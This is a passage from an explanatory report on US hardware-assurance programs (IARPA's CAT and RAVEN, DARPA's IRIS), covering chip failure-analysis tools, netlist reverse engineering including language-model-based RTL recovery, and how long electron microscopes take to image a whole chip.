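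Chipmakers also need failure analysis, but DCG Systems (2011), a California maker of failure-analysis equipment, argued that nobody would investigate its proposed tools in the near term without government money. DCG had an interest in saying so, since it was announcing a government contract. Still, IARPA clearly expected a commercial market to follow, because it required every bidder to submit a commercialization plan. It also claimed ownership of any prototype built with government funds, unless the bidder proposed other terms.

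### Targets, contractors and timing

CAT had four parts, which IARPA called thrusts: circuit edit, fault isolation, logic analysis and fast imaging. In Phase 1, each contractor had to build a laboratory platform and demonstrate it at 22 nm. In Phase 2, it had to build and optimize a prototype that worked at 11 nm.

IARPA lists eight prime contractors: Boston University, Carl Zeiss, DCG Systems, HRL Laboratories, JHT Instruments, Neocera, the University of Maryland and Varioscale. Carl Zeiss (2011), the German optics company, announced on 8 February 2011 that its American subsidiary had won $22.6 million. Two weeks later DCG announced several awards worth more than $17 million over four years. The two companies' contracts come to about $40 million, close to the $46 million in announced TRUST contracts for USC and Raytheon. The total for CAT is unknown. When a bidder asked whether a very expensive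 proposal would fit, IARPA replied that the program had no specific budget.

IARPA also paid for related work outside the program. SAM Daily's *Backside Fault Isolations, Logic Analysis* (2011) records an award to Analytical Solutions that June for a "seedling", IARPA's term for an exploratory project of six to twelve months.

The schedule left little margin for keeping pace with Moore's law. Vigil, Lu and colleagues wrote in *Integrated Circuit Super-Resolution Failure Analysis with Solid Immersion Lenses* (2014) that 22 nm chips had been in production for nearly two years and that 14 nm chips were due within months. If DCG's four years of funding began in early 2011, they ended in early 2015, when a tool that worked only at 22 nm would have been a generation behind. CAT could get ahead of the manufacturers only if Phase 2 succeeded.

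### Circuit edit

Circuit edit means changing the wiring of a finished chip. An operator uses a focused beam of ions (electrically charged atoms) to cut a connection or deposit material that makes a new one. Chip designers use it to try out a correction on a real chip before paying for new masks. Tan, Hallstein and colleagues report in *Exploring Neon GFIS Nano-Machining Applications in Circuit Edit* that Intel has relied on circuit edit since 1989.

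Smaller circuits have thinner layers and wires that are closer together, so a beam that is slightly too wide or cuts slightly too deep damages something the operator wanted to keep. Most circuit-edit machines use gallium ions, which also leave metal in the chip. Carl Zeiss proposed to use helium and other inert gases instead, with an ion source whose beam could be focused to a spot less than 0.35 nm wide. The company already sold a helium microscope with this source, so IARPA was paying to extend an existing product.

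Helium makes a fine beam but removes material slowly. Neon is a compromise that removes material about ten times as fast, with a wider beam. *ORION NanoFab*, a Caltech laboratory's description of the Zeiss machine that followed, lists spot sizes of less than 0.5 nm for helium, 1.9 nm for neon and 5 nm for gallium.

The best public evidence of what the machine could do on a real chip comes from Intel. Tan and colleagues used the machine's neon beam to cut through the silicon from the back of a 22 nm device, stopped at the transistors, and matched the resulting image to the layout. Their abstract doesn't credit IARPA, but it shows the Zeiss platform working at CAT's Phase 1 node. Exposing the transistors only prepares a chip for editing, and their example doesn't include cutting or rewiring a working circuit. They called their results early and acknowledged that neon has limitations.

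### Fault isolation

Fault isolation means narrowing a failure down to one place on the chip, so the analyst knows where to cut. Aerospace Corporation's *Failure In A Haystack* puts the number of possible fault locations in a modern chip at hundreds of billions, and the defect may be only a few nanometers across.

Some methods work from the front of the chip. An analyst can touch tiny needles to exposed contacts and measure the transistors directly. The best equipment in 2009 had six needles. IARPA asked for 13, enough to characterize every transistor in a memory cell at once.

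On a complete chip, though, the package and the layers of metal wiring block the view from the front. Analysts therefore look through the silicon from the back, which restricts them to infrared light because silicon is opaque to shorter wavelengths. The smallest detail a microscope can separate is roughly

0.61 × *λ* / NA

where *λ* is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, depends on how wide a cone of light the lens collects and on the material the light passes through. In air, NA cannot exceed 1, so infrared light of 1,310 nm separates details about 800 nm apart. A solid immersion lens, a small dome of silicon or a similar material pressed against the back of the chip, raises the maximum NA to about 3.5 and brings the limit down to about 230 nm. Even that is too coarse for the most closely spaced transistors, and Vigil and colleagues wrote in 2014 that commercial equipment could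 no longer resolve them.

IARPA asked for a resolution of 150 nm at the 22 nm node and 80 nm at the 11 nm node. One bidder took this to mean that the test chips would have features of those sizes. IARPA replied that the tool only had to identify the faulty transistor, and that the nearest other transistor would be several feature widths away. A tool can do this without a sharp image if it can trace a signal to a single transistor.

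DCG's tool for this job shines a laser on the chip while a tester runs it on the verge of failure. The light slightly disturbs whatever transistor it hits, and the analyst looks for the places where this changes the test result. At recent nodes, an ordinary laser could leave dozens of suspect transistors. DCG's version uses a wavelength that affects silicon only where the light is intense enough for the silicon to absorb two photons together, which confines the disturbance to a smaller spot.

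*Two Photon Absorption Laser Assisted Device Alteration Using CW 1340 Nm Laser* (Niu, Pardy and colleagues, 2010) reported the same effect on a 32 nm Intel processor three months before DCG announced its awards. IARPA funded its development, and *Two-photon laser-assisted device alteration in silicon integrated-circuits* (Serrels, Erington and colleagues, 2013) contains the most detailed public measurements from any CAT contractor. The paper credits an IARPA contract without naming CAT, but several of the researchers worked at DCG and the tool matches the one in DCG's announcement.

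Serrels and colleagues tested the method on a 28 nm chip. They distinguished two neighboring transistors and measured the distance between them as 98 ± 5 nm. The distance in the design files was 117 nm. The measurement meets IARPA's 150 nm goal but not its 80 nm goal, and the chip was a little coarser than the program called for. They also measured how long a signal took to travel along a 97-micrometer wire, which was 140 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), with a precision approaching 10 picoseconds. A simulation gave the same delay, but only for a particular assumed value of the electric charge that the laser injected, which makes the agreement less impressive.

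They concluded that the method could now work below 14 nm. That projection calls for caution because the two transistors were of opposite types. The laser pushed the test result toward a pass at one and a failure at the other, which made them easier to separate. The experiment didn't show that the method could distinguish two transistors of the same type at that distance. The method was also slow. At the paper's scan settings, the 650 images behind the 98 nm figure would have taken about an hour and a half to collect, all from one tiny region. An analyst would need another method to find the right area first.

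Neocera, another contractor, had a method that could do this. Its magnetic sensor, described by Venkatesan, Knauss and Schwartz (2001), maps the fields produced by currents inside a chip and can locate a short circuit in a buried layer. Magnetic fields pass through material that blocks light, so the method suits the stacked chips that IARPA wanted to cover. It is not clear what Neocera achieved under CAT. Recent simulations in *Performance of a 3D Magnetic Inverse for Fault Localization*, which has no stated link to the program, suggest that with a strong enough signal, the error in locating a current is typically under a thousandth of its distance from the sensor. For a current half a millimeter away, that is under half a micrometer, which narrows the search a great deal but isn't precise enough to identify a single transistor.

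### Logic analysis

In logic analysis, the analyst maps which transistors in a running chip are on, which are off and when they switch, to see whether the circuit is doing what its designers intended. This also works from the back of the chip with infrared light. A switching transistor changes how much light the silicon around it reflects by only a few parts per million, according to Vigil and colleagues. The analyst can't simply raise the laser power, because too much would alter the chip.

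IARPA wanted to isolate individual transistors, so it set stricter resolution goals here than for fault isolation: 90 nm at the 22 nm node and 45 nm at the 11 nm node. It expected the analyst to thin the silicon at the spot of interest and bring the lens closer. At a wavelength of 1,310 nm, a near-perfect immersion lens can separate features 230 nm apart, which is more than twice the 90 nm goal, so contractors could not have met that goal at that wavelength with better lenses alone.

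Boston University worked on this problem as a prime contractor and as DCG's partner. Vigil and colleagues at the university described several improvements, though it is unclear how much of the work IARPA funded. An adjustable mirror corrected the blur that appears when the silicon is a few micrometers too thick or too thin. Comparing the reflected light with a reference beam made the measurement 50 to 100 times more sensitive, and the group used this method to map activity in a 32 nm chip. Reshaping the laser beam shrank its spot by about 20 percent. Software that used the shapes expected from the chip's layout improved the resolution of very small objects by 30 percent.

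These gains are useful but not enough to reach 45 nm. The finest test pattern in the group's beam-shaping experiment had lines repeating every 224 nm. The software sharpens an image by assuming that the chip contains the shapes designers normally use, so an inspector looking for a hardware Trojan would have to make sure that it hadn't changed an unexpected shape into a familiar one.

### Fast imaging

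The fast imaging thrust came closest to what TRUST's inspectors needed because it involved photographing an entire chip layer by layer. IARPA asked contractors to image a chip of one square centimeter and expected them to remove the layers by hand in Phase 1, though it allowed automatic methods.

Halving the feature size quadruples the amount of data. With four pixels across the smallest feature, imaging one layer of a square centimeter requires about 3.3 trillion pixels at 22 nm and about 13 trillion at 11 nm. The largest chips that the Aerospace Corporation describes cover eight square centimeters and have up to 17 layers of wiring. No measured results for this thrust appear to be public. IARPA later funded RAVEN, which suggests that CAT did not solve the problem, at least for newer chips.

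None of the published results from the other thrusts reaches 11 nm either. They demonstrate tools on chips between 32 and 22 nm, roughly what Phase 1 required. The contractors may have reported further progress to IARPA without publishing it.

### The tools at Sandia

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons and makes some of its own chips, was chosen in 2015 to receive four advanced analysis tools from CAT, according to its *Microelectronics & microsystems*. The government may have had the tools to give because IARPA owns prototypes by default. Sandia wrote that most commercial analysis equipment could not handle parts at 22 nm and below, and that the new tools had already enabled new research in preparing silicon samples and in high-resolution imaging. It added that the tools were serving a variety of "mission area needs" but gave no measurements and did not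 describe any chip it had examined.

Sandia identified only one of the four tools, a Zeiss ORION NanoFab, in a photograph. The others are unknown, but one may have come from Varioscale, whose CAT project developed tools for preparing a chip from the back. *FIB Trenching for Backside Circuit Operations*, a later paper by Salazar, Shul and colleagues from Sandia and Varioscale, covers cutting through the silicon to reach the transistors. It describes circuit edit from the back as a crucial capability for advanced chips.

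Zeiss offered the NanoFab to industry and universities as well as government laboratories. Laser Focus World's *Carl Zeiss Microscopy nanofabrication tool uses neon ions* (2012) covered its commercial launch in November 2012, about three years before Sandia's selection. It is hard to say how much of the tool IARPA paid for. The contract covered applications of the same ion source, and the neon beam arrived while the work was presumably under way, but *The High Brightness Neon Beam*, by Notte, Huang and colleagues at Zeiss, credited many years of progress by a variety of developers. Sandia's machine may also have had features that the commercial model lacked. Varioscale makes a commercial machine too, the VarioMill, which thins chips by grinding and polishing along the curve of their surface, but it is unclear whether it was developed from the CAT prototype.

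## DARPA's IRIS program and the recovery of a chip's function without its design

TRUST's inspectors always had a trusted design to compare with the chip. The government has no such design for most commercial parts, because their makers don't supply the layouts. In 2010 DARPA began a second program, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), to deal with such chips. An IRIS analyst would have to work out what a chip actually did from the chip itself and a limited description of what it was supposed to do.

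### A harder question than TRUST's

According to DARPA's *IRIS* web page, the agency wanted to derive the function of digital, analog and mixed-signal chips without destroying them. The solicitation of 15 September 2010, quoted by Defense Industry Daily, called for technology to determine "unambiguously" whether anyone had maliciously modified a chip.

TRUST looked for any change from the reference design, so it did not have to determine whether a change was malicious. An analyst with no reference design has the harder task of understanding each part of the circuit and then deciding whether it belongs there. A test mode that the maker forgot to remove may use the same kind of circuitry as a deliberate back door, so even a perfect account of what the circuit does might not show whether it is malicious.

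DARPA also wanted to know how long a chip would last, which can't be determined from its circuit. DARPA's page lists four ways chips age: a transistor's switching threshold drifts under prolonged voltage and heat, fast-moving charges lodge in the insulation around the transistor, the insulation eventually breaks down, and current slowly pushes metal atoms out of the wires.

Laboratories usually estimate lifespan by wearing out many chips, but a buyer of old or rare parts may have only a few. DARPA wanted to make the estimate from a "significantly reduced number of samples", according to a contracting document in SAM Daily's *IRIS Test Article Generation* (2011). A small sample can miss a rare failure, just as it can miss Trojans that are present in only some chips. If ten chips all survive a simulated service life, the laboratory can rule out, with 90 percent confidence, only failure rates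 above about 21 percent. Ruling out rates above 1 percent takes 230 surviving chips.

DARPA hoped to get around this by modeling how transistors age. An analyst who understands the physics and can measure how far a transistor has drifted may be able to predict when it will fail. Testing a few chips might then be enough, provided the rest of the batch is like them. That September, DARPA (2014) announced that IRIS was making methods for determining lifespan available to the government and the armed services, but it gave no figures for their accuracy.

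### Contracts and dates

Defense Industry Daily lists two awards to USC for IRIS test articles, $6.6 million in February 2011 and $8.4 million in August 2012. They are almost certainly two parts of a single award, because both have the same contract number and their sum matches the $14,944,522 total that the original notice in SAM Daily gives for work in two phases. The money paid for manufactured chips as well as design files for ASICs and FPGAs.

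Contracts for the analysts followed in the summer of 2011. *Can Darpa Fix the Cybersecurity 'Problem From Hell?'* (2011), a news article that survives as a repost on a blog, reports nine contracts worth $49 million in two months, to seven companies and two universities. Two SAM Daily notices from those months are consistent with this. *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS)* (2011) records Case Western Reserve University's award in June, and the other notice records Raytheon's in July, worth about $10 million. If the $49 million total is right, the first round of IRIS cost about $64 million, including the test articles.

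There was little public evidence of sabotage at the time. The same article quotes a 2009 White House review that found few documented cases of clear, deliberate subversion. When asked at a congressional hearing whether he knew of any, Homeland Security official Greg Schaffer said he was aware of instances but gave no details.

USC's test-article work was due to end in July 2014, but the program continued. In March 2016 DARPA awarded Boeing $2.3 million for a third phase, with an option for another $2.1 million, according to SAM Daily's *Integrity and Reliability of Integrate CircuitS (IRIS)* (2016). SAM Daily also records that USC received $690,871 that month for the first part of its own Phase III work. The latest end date in the public record is 31 May 2018, for a $264,184 grant to the researcher Yu Cao, listed in Arizona Board of Regents' *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits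 (IRIS) Phase III*. DARPA's page describes the program as complete but gives no date.

IRIS's scores are as hard to find as TRUST's. The abstract of USC's report on the test articles, *IRIS (Integrity and Reliability in Integrated Circuits) Test Article Generation (ITAG)* (Draper and French, 2015), explains what they were for but not how well anyone did on them. However, some of the program's university research was published openly, and it shows how software can interpret a circuit with no labels.

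### From unlabeled gates to an adder

The software starts from a flat netlist. Designers think in larger units, such as a 32-bit number, a register that stores it or an adder that sums two such numbers. These groupings are lost in manufacturing, so the analyst sees thousands of gates with no boundaries between units.

*Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis*, a 2013 paper by Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues at Princeton University, describes methods for finding the boundaries. DARPA paid for the research through an IRIS grant, according to a footnote in the paper. The researchers' software first looks for small pieces of circuit that designers repeat once per bit. It then joins the pieces into multi-bit parts and uses those parts to find others.

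An adder makes a good example. Suppose the netlist contains these five gates, where *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> are signals from elsewhere in the chip:

*g*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>2</sub>

*g*<sub>2</sub> = *g*<sub>1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>3</sub>

*g*<sub>3</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> AND *x*<sub>2</sub>

*g*<sub>4</sub> = *g*<sub>1</sub> AND *x*<sub>3</sub>

*g*<sub>5</sub> = *g*<sub>3</sub> OR *g*<sub>4</sub>

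For each gate, the software lists the small sets of signals, called cuts, that completely determine its output. The output of *g*<sub>5</sub> depends on *g*<sub>3</sub> and *g*<sub>4</sub>, so those two signals are one cut. Tracing back further gives several more, including {*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>}. The Princeton software considers every cut of up to six signals and found an average of 15 to 35 per gate. Larger cuts would have been far more numerous.

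Next, the software works out what the gate computes from each cut. Three signals have only eight combinations of 0 and 1, and *g*<sub>5</sub> is 1 whenever at least two of the three are 1. This is the carry function, usually written *ab* + *bc* + *ca*, which gives the digit to carry when adding three bits. No gate in the list computes *bc* or *ca*, so a program that searched for the structure of the textbook formula would have missed it. Comparing functions finds the carry however the designer's tools built it. In the same way, the software identifies *g*<sub>2</sub> as the sum bit because it is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1.

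A single carry gate isn't enough to identify an adder, so the software looks for a chain of them. For example, it might find the carry function at *g*<sub>10</sub> with *g*<sub>5</sub> as an input, at *g*<sub>15</sub> with *g*<sub>10</sub> as an input, and at *g*<sub>20</sub> with *g*<sub>15</sub> as an input. Each carry feeds the next, as in addition on paper. These 20 gates are a four-bit adder, and the order of the chain shows which bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8.

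The chain also shows which signals belong together, since each stage takes one bit from each of the two numbers being added. Swapping those two bits doesn't affect the result, so the analyst can't determine from the chain alone which bit came from which number. Other circuitry may settle this. If one bit from every stage arrives through a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of its inputs, and a single control signal operates all four multiplexers, those four bits probably make up one number.

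Engineers call such a group of bits a word. Once the software has some words, it follows them through the circuit. When all the bits of a word enter gates of the same kind, connected in the same way, the outputs probably form a word too. In the largest Princeton test circuit, the software started with 758 words and obtained 2,461 by following them in this way.

Words help the software identify parts that have no simple chain, such as fast adders that compute several carries at once. The software cuts out the gates between one set of words and another, treats them as a possible module and compares their function with a library of known parts. The comparison has to allow for inputs that are in any order and for some that are inverted.

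Parts with memory need a different approach. In a binary counter, each bit flips only when all the lower bits are 1, as when 011 becomes 100. The software finds groups of storage elements with the right pattern of connections, then uses a logic solver to check that they follow this rule in every case. It uses much the same method to look for shift registers, which pass bits along a line. For a small memory, it checks that every address selects exactly one stored bit for each output, and that writing to one word can't change another.

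### What 51 to 93 percent means

Subramanyan and colleagues tried the software on eight circuits with 944 to 14,291 gates. It assigned between 51 and 93 percent of each circuit's gates to a part that it recognized, and 78 percent of all 39,136 gates together. The whole job took less than 16 minutes on one computer. The best result was for a simple 16-bit processor and the worst for the controller of a voting machine. (The text of the paper puts all three of the largest circuits above 75 percent, but its own table gives 70 percent for one of them, a copy of the 8051 microcontroller. The overall figure agrees with the table.)

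The difference between the processor and the voting machine comes from the kind of logic each contains. Processors contain a lot of circuitry that handles numbers, which designers build by repeating the same piece for every bit. The method was designed for this repetitive circuitry, and most of what it couldn't identify in the smaller circuits was control logic, which is irregular. This is a problem for anyone looking for a Trojan, because a trigger that waits for a rare condition is also control logic.

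Recognizing gates is also not enough to understand a chip. Collins's example of a Trojan for TRUST was a comparator that checks for the value 234. Software like Princeton's might correctly label it as a comparator, but Princeton's software found 31 equality comparators in its largest test circuit, and the label doesn't show which ones belong there. The paper reports how many gates the software could assign to a part, but not how often those parts matched units in the original design. When two inferred parts included the same gate, the researchers sometimes left the conflict for a person to resolve.

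Like most published work in the field, the study assumed an error-free netlist. The researchers generated theirs from design code, mostly from a public library, rather than from images of a chip.

In a larger study from the same research, *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2014) answered part of this criticism. They applied the methods to a complete system on a chip with more than 375,000 logic elements and covered 68 percent of them, so the approach scaled to a realistic design. Coverage of the individual test circuits ranged from 45 to 93 percent. The output also helped a human analyst find Trojans in an unlabeled netlist. This is closer to the goal of IRIS, though the analyst still had to make the judgment.

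### Netlist analysis in 2025 and 2026

Netlist analysis became a busy field after IRIS, but researchers seldom built on one another's tools. Of the 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering that Karadağ and colleagues surveyed, 77 were about netlist analysis. The team tested all 30 sets of software or data released with the 187 papers and could reproduce the main results for only seven. The other attempts usually failed because something was missing, such as the test data or the correct answers.

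The Princeton methods label parts of a netlist. Newer methods use language models to write out the whole circuit as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, the form in which engineers normally design digital chips. Gate-Breaker, an early attempt in 2025, gave a model the entire netlist at once and checked its answer by simulation, but this worked less well on complicated circuits.

Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, found that dividing the netlist in the right places helps a great deal. Their system, LOCA, groups related storage elements, such as the bits of one register, and collects all the logic that determines each group's next value. It gives each piece to a separate model, which rewrites it as short, readable code. A conventional program then tries to prove that the new code always behaves like the original gates. If the proof fails,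 the model gets an input for which its code gives the wrong output and tries again. Other models combine the pieces, with another proof at each step.

The researchers counted a result as a success if it was provably equivalent to the netlist and removed more than 60 percent of the basic logic operations. The second condition excluded gate-by-gate copies, which would also pass the proof. They tried 21 combinations of model and circuit. LOCA succeeded at least once in 17 of them, compared with six for models given the whole netlist. It succeeded in 88 of 119 runs, compared with 7 of 152 for the standard whole-netlist prompt. With the cheapest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, a typical run cost less than a dollar.

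Smaller pieces alone don't explain the improvement. On two of the circuits, Efe and colleagues also used standard algorithms to divide the netlist into pieces of similar size, ignoring what the registers did, and none of those runs succeeded. Memorization of public designs doesn't fully explain the improvement either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered one public design from the whole netlist in four of five attempts, but failed once the researchers had altered the design in four places. LOCA recovered the altered version every time with the weaker model.

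Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, obtained exact results on all 30 circuits from a 2022 design-software contest. Their system uses a language model to choose which tests to run. In one case, automatic methods had failed on a circuit that added two inputs, so the model chose tests near a suspicious boundary. A sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 contributed −512. A signed 10-bit number runs from −512 to 511, so the circuit was evidently storing the sum in that format and wrapping around when it overflowed. The model corrected its code, which then passed an exact check. All of the contest circuits were combinational, meaning their outputs depend only on the current inputs, so the contest didn't test whether RTLREX could handle a Trojan that counts events before it acts.

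An inspector needs the proof even more than the readable code. The code could leave out a rare trigger, which is what the inspector is looking for, and random simulation would probably not reveal the omission. Tang and colleagues criticize an earlier tool, WolFEx, for reporting success when its checker ran out of time without finding a difference. That might be acceptable to an engineer who wants to reuse an old circuit, but not to someone inspecting a weapon's chip.

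However, the proof shows only that the code matches the netlist, not that the netlist matches the chip. If poor image alignment attached a via to the wrong wire, the system would produce readable code for the wrong circuit and prove it correct. Efe and colleagues worked with clean netlists with every gate's function known, but they also tested what happens without that knowledge by giving each type of gate a false label in a circuit of only 43 gates. After simulation eliminated many possibilities, 379 interpretations remained, and the true one produced the most compact code by only a narrow margin. This problem could well arise in practice, because Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells in real chips that look alike under the microscope but do different things.

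Circuit size is still a limitation too. An earlier version of LOCA recovered a 20,794-gate subset of Intel's 80386 processor, its largest success, in one of two runs. The largest circuit the final version recovered had 4,909 gates. These circuits are similar in size to Princeton's eight from 2013 and much smaller than the system on a chip from 2014. The new methods recover far more about a circuit, but they haven't yet been shown to do so for a whole modern chip.

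### Looking through the back of the chip

All of these methods need a complete netlist, and the established way to get one is to take a chip apart. DARPA had asked IRIS for non-destructive methods. The instrument DARPA publicized most, a scanning optical microscope, leaves the circuit intact but provides a different kind of information from a netlist.

A scanning optical microscope moves a focused laser spot across the chip line by line. Beaudoin and Cole's *Physics of Laser-Based Failure Analysis* explains that the light's effect on the circuit depends on its wavelength. Below about 1,100 nm, the light has enough energy to free electrons in the silicon, which creates small currents near the transistors. At longer wavelengths, it mostly heats the metal and other conducting parts, which changes their electrical resistance.

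In both cases the chip itself serves as the detector. The analyst monitors the power supply and maps where the laser was pointing whenever the voltage or current changed. A defect may show up on the map as a spot that responds differently from its surroundings. The laser heats the chip only slightly. In Beaudoin and Cole's simulation of a small aluminum wire, each milliwatt of laser power raised the temperature by about half a degree, and the wire reached its final temperature in less than ten microseconds. The same kind of microscope can also measure reflected light to show which transistors are switching, as in CAT's logic analysis.

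DARPA announced on 30 September 2014 that SRI International, a research institute and IRIS contractor, had supplied an Advanced Scanning Optical Microscope to the Navy's Crane laboratory. Crane would use it for forensic work, including on chips that law enforcement had confiscated. According to the announcement, the microscope's narrow infrared beam probes circuits "at nanometer levels" and reveals how a chip is built and what its circuits do, down to the transistor.

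The phrase about nanometers should be read with care because DARPA gave neither a wavelength nor a resolution. Infrared light limits this instrument's resolution, as it did for CAT's. Beaudoin and Cole estimate that even with a solid immersion lens, a 1,340 nm laser makes a spot about 270 nm wide, which is too wide to trace the individual wires of a modern chip. An analyst could use the instrument to see where a chip is active and compare it with a good one, but would need another method to read out an unknown chip's complete netlist.

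Crane already had experience with such methods. *Application of Advanced Back-Side Optical Techniques in ASICs* (Martin, Beilin and colleagues, 2013) describes two investigations by engineers from Crane and the Draper Laboratory, and gives a much better idea of how the work is done than the announcement does.

The first chip worked at low speed but failed when its clock ran faster than 2 MHz. Its acceptance test had used 500 kHz, so nobody noticed the fault until the chip was in a module. The engineers ran the faulty chip and a good one and compared the faint infrared light that active transistors emit. One spot glowed only in the faulty chip. They polished through the package from the back, and a laser image showed a break in the normal pattern at the same place. Measurements of the switching transistors confirmed that the fault began there. Finally, the engineers cut into the chip with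 an ion beam and found four transistors without the metal compound that should have connected them properly to the wiring. A speck of dirt had probably landed there during manufacture.

The second chip had a single faulty memory cell, which failed only after exposure to radiation and recovered after a week in an oven. The laser image showed nothing unusual because the defect was smaller than the laser's wavelength. But the laser's heat made the cell fail again when the beam hit one transistor, so the engineers knew where to cut. They found a short circuit inside that transistor.

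Both investigations succeeded, but under easier conditions than those IRIS was meant to address. The engineers had a symptom to follow in each case. For the first chip, they also had a good chip for comparison, and the circuit diagram and layout to help identify what they saw. Although the optical methods left the circuits working, the engineers still had to cut into both chips to find out what was wrong.

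### The virtual laboratory and its reported case

Few laboratories have all of this equipment, and an investigation produces a lot of data. On 9 December 2014, DARPA (2014) announced a "virtual lab" to help Crane and the Air Force Research Laboratory work together. It combined chip-design software with a system for sharing large files, and a website let government researchers communicate with the program's contractors in companies and universities. Members could apply their tools to the same test articles and compare findings.

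DARPA illustrated the benefits of IRIS with an investigation by Crane, USC's Information Sciences Institute and the Air Force laboratory at Wright-Patterson. The team found the design fault that was making some chips behave erratically and corrected it with a 1,340 nm laser, which physically altered the circuit. Such a repair normally requires a focused ion beam, which risks destroying the chip. DARPA called the new technique proprietary and did not explain how it worked.

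If the account is accurate, the three organizations together found a fault in a real circuit and changed the circuit without cutting into it. This is useful for failure analysis and possibly for circuit edit. But the fault was in the design, and DARPA didn't suggest that anyone had put it there on purpose. The team also had erratic behavior to investigate, whereas a dormant Trojan would produce no such symptom.

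DARPA left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the task's difficulty, including the chip's type and technology node and how long the work took. It also didn't say whether the team had the design. USC made the program's test articles, so the chips may have been its own, and the investigators could then have had every file they wanted. The case therefore doesn't show that they could work out an unfamiliar chip's function from limited specifications.

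DARPA described the method as non-invasive and said it preserved the chip's value as evidence in later forensic work. The method uses a laser that physically alters the circuitry, which is hard to reconcile with "non-invasive" even if the chip still works afterwards. A court or an intelligence agency using the chip as evidence would presumably want the team to record the fault thoroughly before repairing it.

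## IARPA's RAVEN program and the problem of imaging an advanced chip quickly

RAVEN is an IARPA program for quickly imaging chips made at advanced nodes. Its dates, targets and results could not be documented here. According to published work on electron microscopes, a microscope sharp enough to show a chip's smallest wires takes a very long time to image the whole chip. CAT's fast-imaging contractors faced the same problem.

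### Nine days for one layer

An ordinary scanning electron microscope measures one point at a time. Reclik, Gerlach and colleagues (2026), in *SPARSE*, a paper on scanning large samples of steel, give the time for one image as

*t* = (dwell time × pixels) + (return time × rows) + overhead

The dwell time is how long the beam stays on each pixel, and the return time is how long the beam takes to get back to the start of the next row. A large chip has so many pixels that dwell time usually matters most.

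The largest chip the Aerospace Corporation describes is 800 mm². Imaging one layer of it with pixels 10 nm across requires 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> pixels. A microscope that recorded 10<sup>7</sup> pixels a second, a dwell time of a tenth of a microsecond, would take 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, to image one layer, and about 157 days to image 17 layers of wiring. This estimate excludes time for delayering, refocusing and repeating bad images.

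Real laboratories have worked much more slowly. *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry*, by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, lists scan times for a smart card chip 1.5 mm on each side. At the finest setting, where the pixels were also about 10 nm across, one layer took 9 hours 23 minutes with a dwell time of one microsecond and 265 hours with 32 microseconds. An 800 mm² chip has 356 times the area, so one layer would take about 139 days with the shorter dwell time and almost 11 years with the longer one.

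In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues imaged four chips, and Dorschel and colleagues later reused the images. Imaging one layer of each chip took between 23 and 53 hours, for an area of only one or two square millimeters. At those rates, one layer of an 800 mm² chip would take between 14 months and four and a half years.

The 10 nm pixel is optimistic too. *Intel 4 Process Node In Detail* (Smith, 2022) reports that the closest wires in that Intel process repeat every 30 nm, so a wire and the gap beside it are each roughly 15 nm wide. At 10 nm per pixel, only one or two pixels fit across a wire, and an analyst could easily miss a break. Fitting four pixels across each wire and gap would require 3.75 nm pixels. The image would then have seven times as many pixels, and the lowest layer alone would take 66 days at the same 10<sup>7</sup> pixels a second.

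### Why one beam can't simply scan faster

Spending less time on each pixel speeds up imaging, but fewer electrons hit the pixel. The number that arrive varies randomly by about its square root. With 210 electrons per pixel, the variation is about 7 percent. With a tenth of the time per pixel, there are 21 electrons and the variation is 22 percent, which can hide a faint edge between two materials.

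A stronger beam would restore the count, but *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* (Eberle, Mikula and colleagues, 2015) explains that electrons packed more tightly into a beam repel one another, which blurs the spot. Detectors are also limited in speed, partly because electrons with different energies arrive at different times. Semiconductor Engineering's *E-Beam Inspection Proves Essential For Advanced Nodes* adds that insulating surfaces accumulate charge under the beam, which distorts the image, and that raising the beam's energy to get a clearer picture faster can damage delicate structures.

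Another option is to accept noisy images and rely on software to interpret them. *Histogram-based Auto Segmentation* (Wilson, Asadizanjani and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach because imaging accounts for most of the time spent reverse engineering a chip. The software, which needs no training examples, smooths the image, counts how often each brightness level occurs and treats each peak as a different material. Metal wires were easy to separate. The hardest layer was the polysilicon, which forms the transistors' gates, because noise made neighboring shapes run together. Wilson and colleagues prefer splitting one shape to merging two, since a false merger can change the function of the recovered circuit.

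In their test images, though, the beam spent 10 microseconds on each pixel, a hundred times longer than in the nine-day calculation. So the results don't show that the software could handle the noise at the calculation's faster speed.

The work of Puschner and colleagues shows more clearly how poor images affect an inspection. They changed the design files at 40 places, among 3.4 million cells, so that the real chips would appear to contain Trojans. Their software found all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced ones. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, which also produced 360 false alarms. Puschner and colleagues suggested using a better microscope or better software, and a later study by Dorschel and colleagues showed that better software was enough for these particular changes.

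Software can't recover what the microscope didn't record, such as a change to the implanted regions of a transistor. Dorschel and colleagues expect good, uniform images of those regions across an entire chip to be costly and difficult to obtain. They left such images out of their study because they wanted a method cheap enough to use at scale.

### Coarser images for the upper layers

The 157-day figure assumes that every layer needs the same tiny pixels, but layers with larger wires can be imaged with larger pixels. Wires are finest near the transistors and far larger near the top, because the upper ones carry power and signals over longer distances. If pixel size grows in proportion to wire spacing, a layer with twice the spacing needs a quarter as many pixels.

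Smith lists the spacing for each of Intel 4's 18 wiring layers. The table applies those spacings to an 800 mm² chip, with 10 nm pixels on the lowest layer and the same rate of 10<sup>7</sup> pixels a second.

| Wiring layers | Spacing (nm) | Number of layers | Imaging time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal 0 | 30 | 1 | 9.3 |
| Metal 1 to 4 | 45–50 | 4 | 14.9 |
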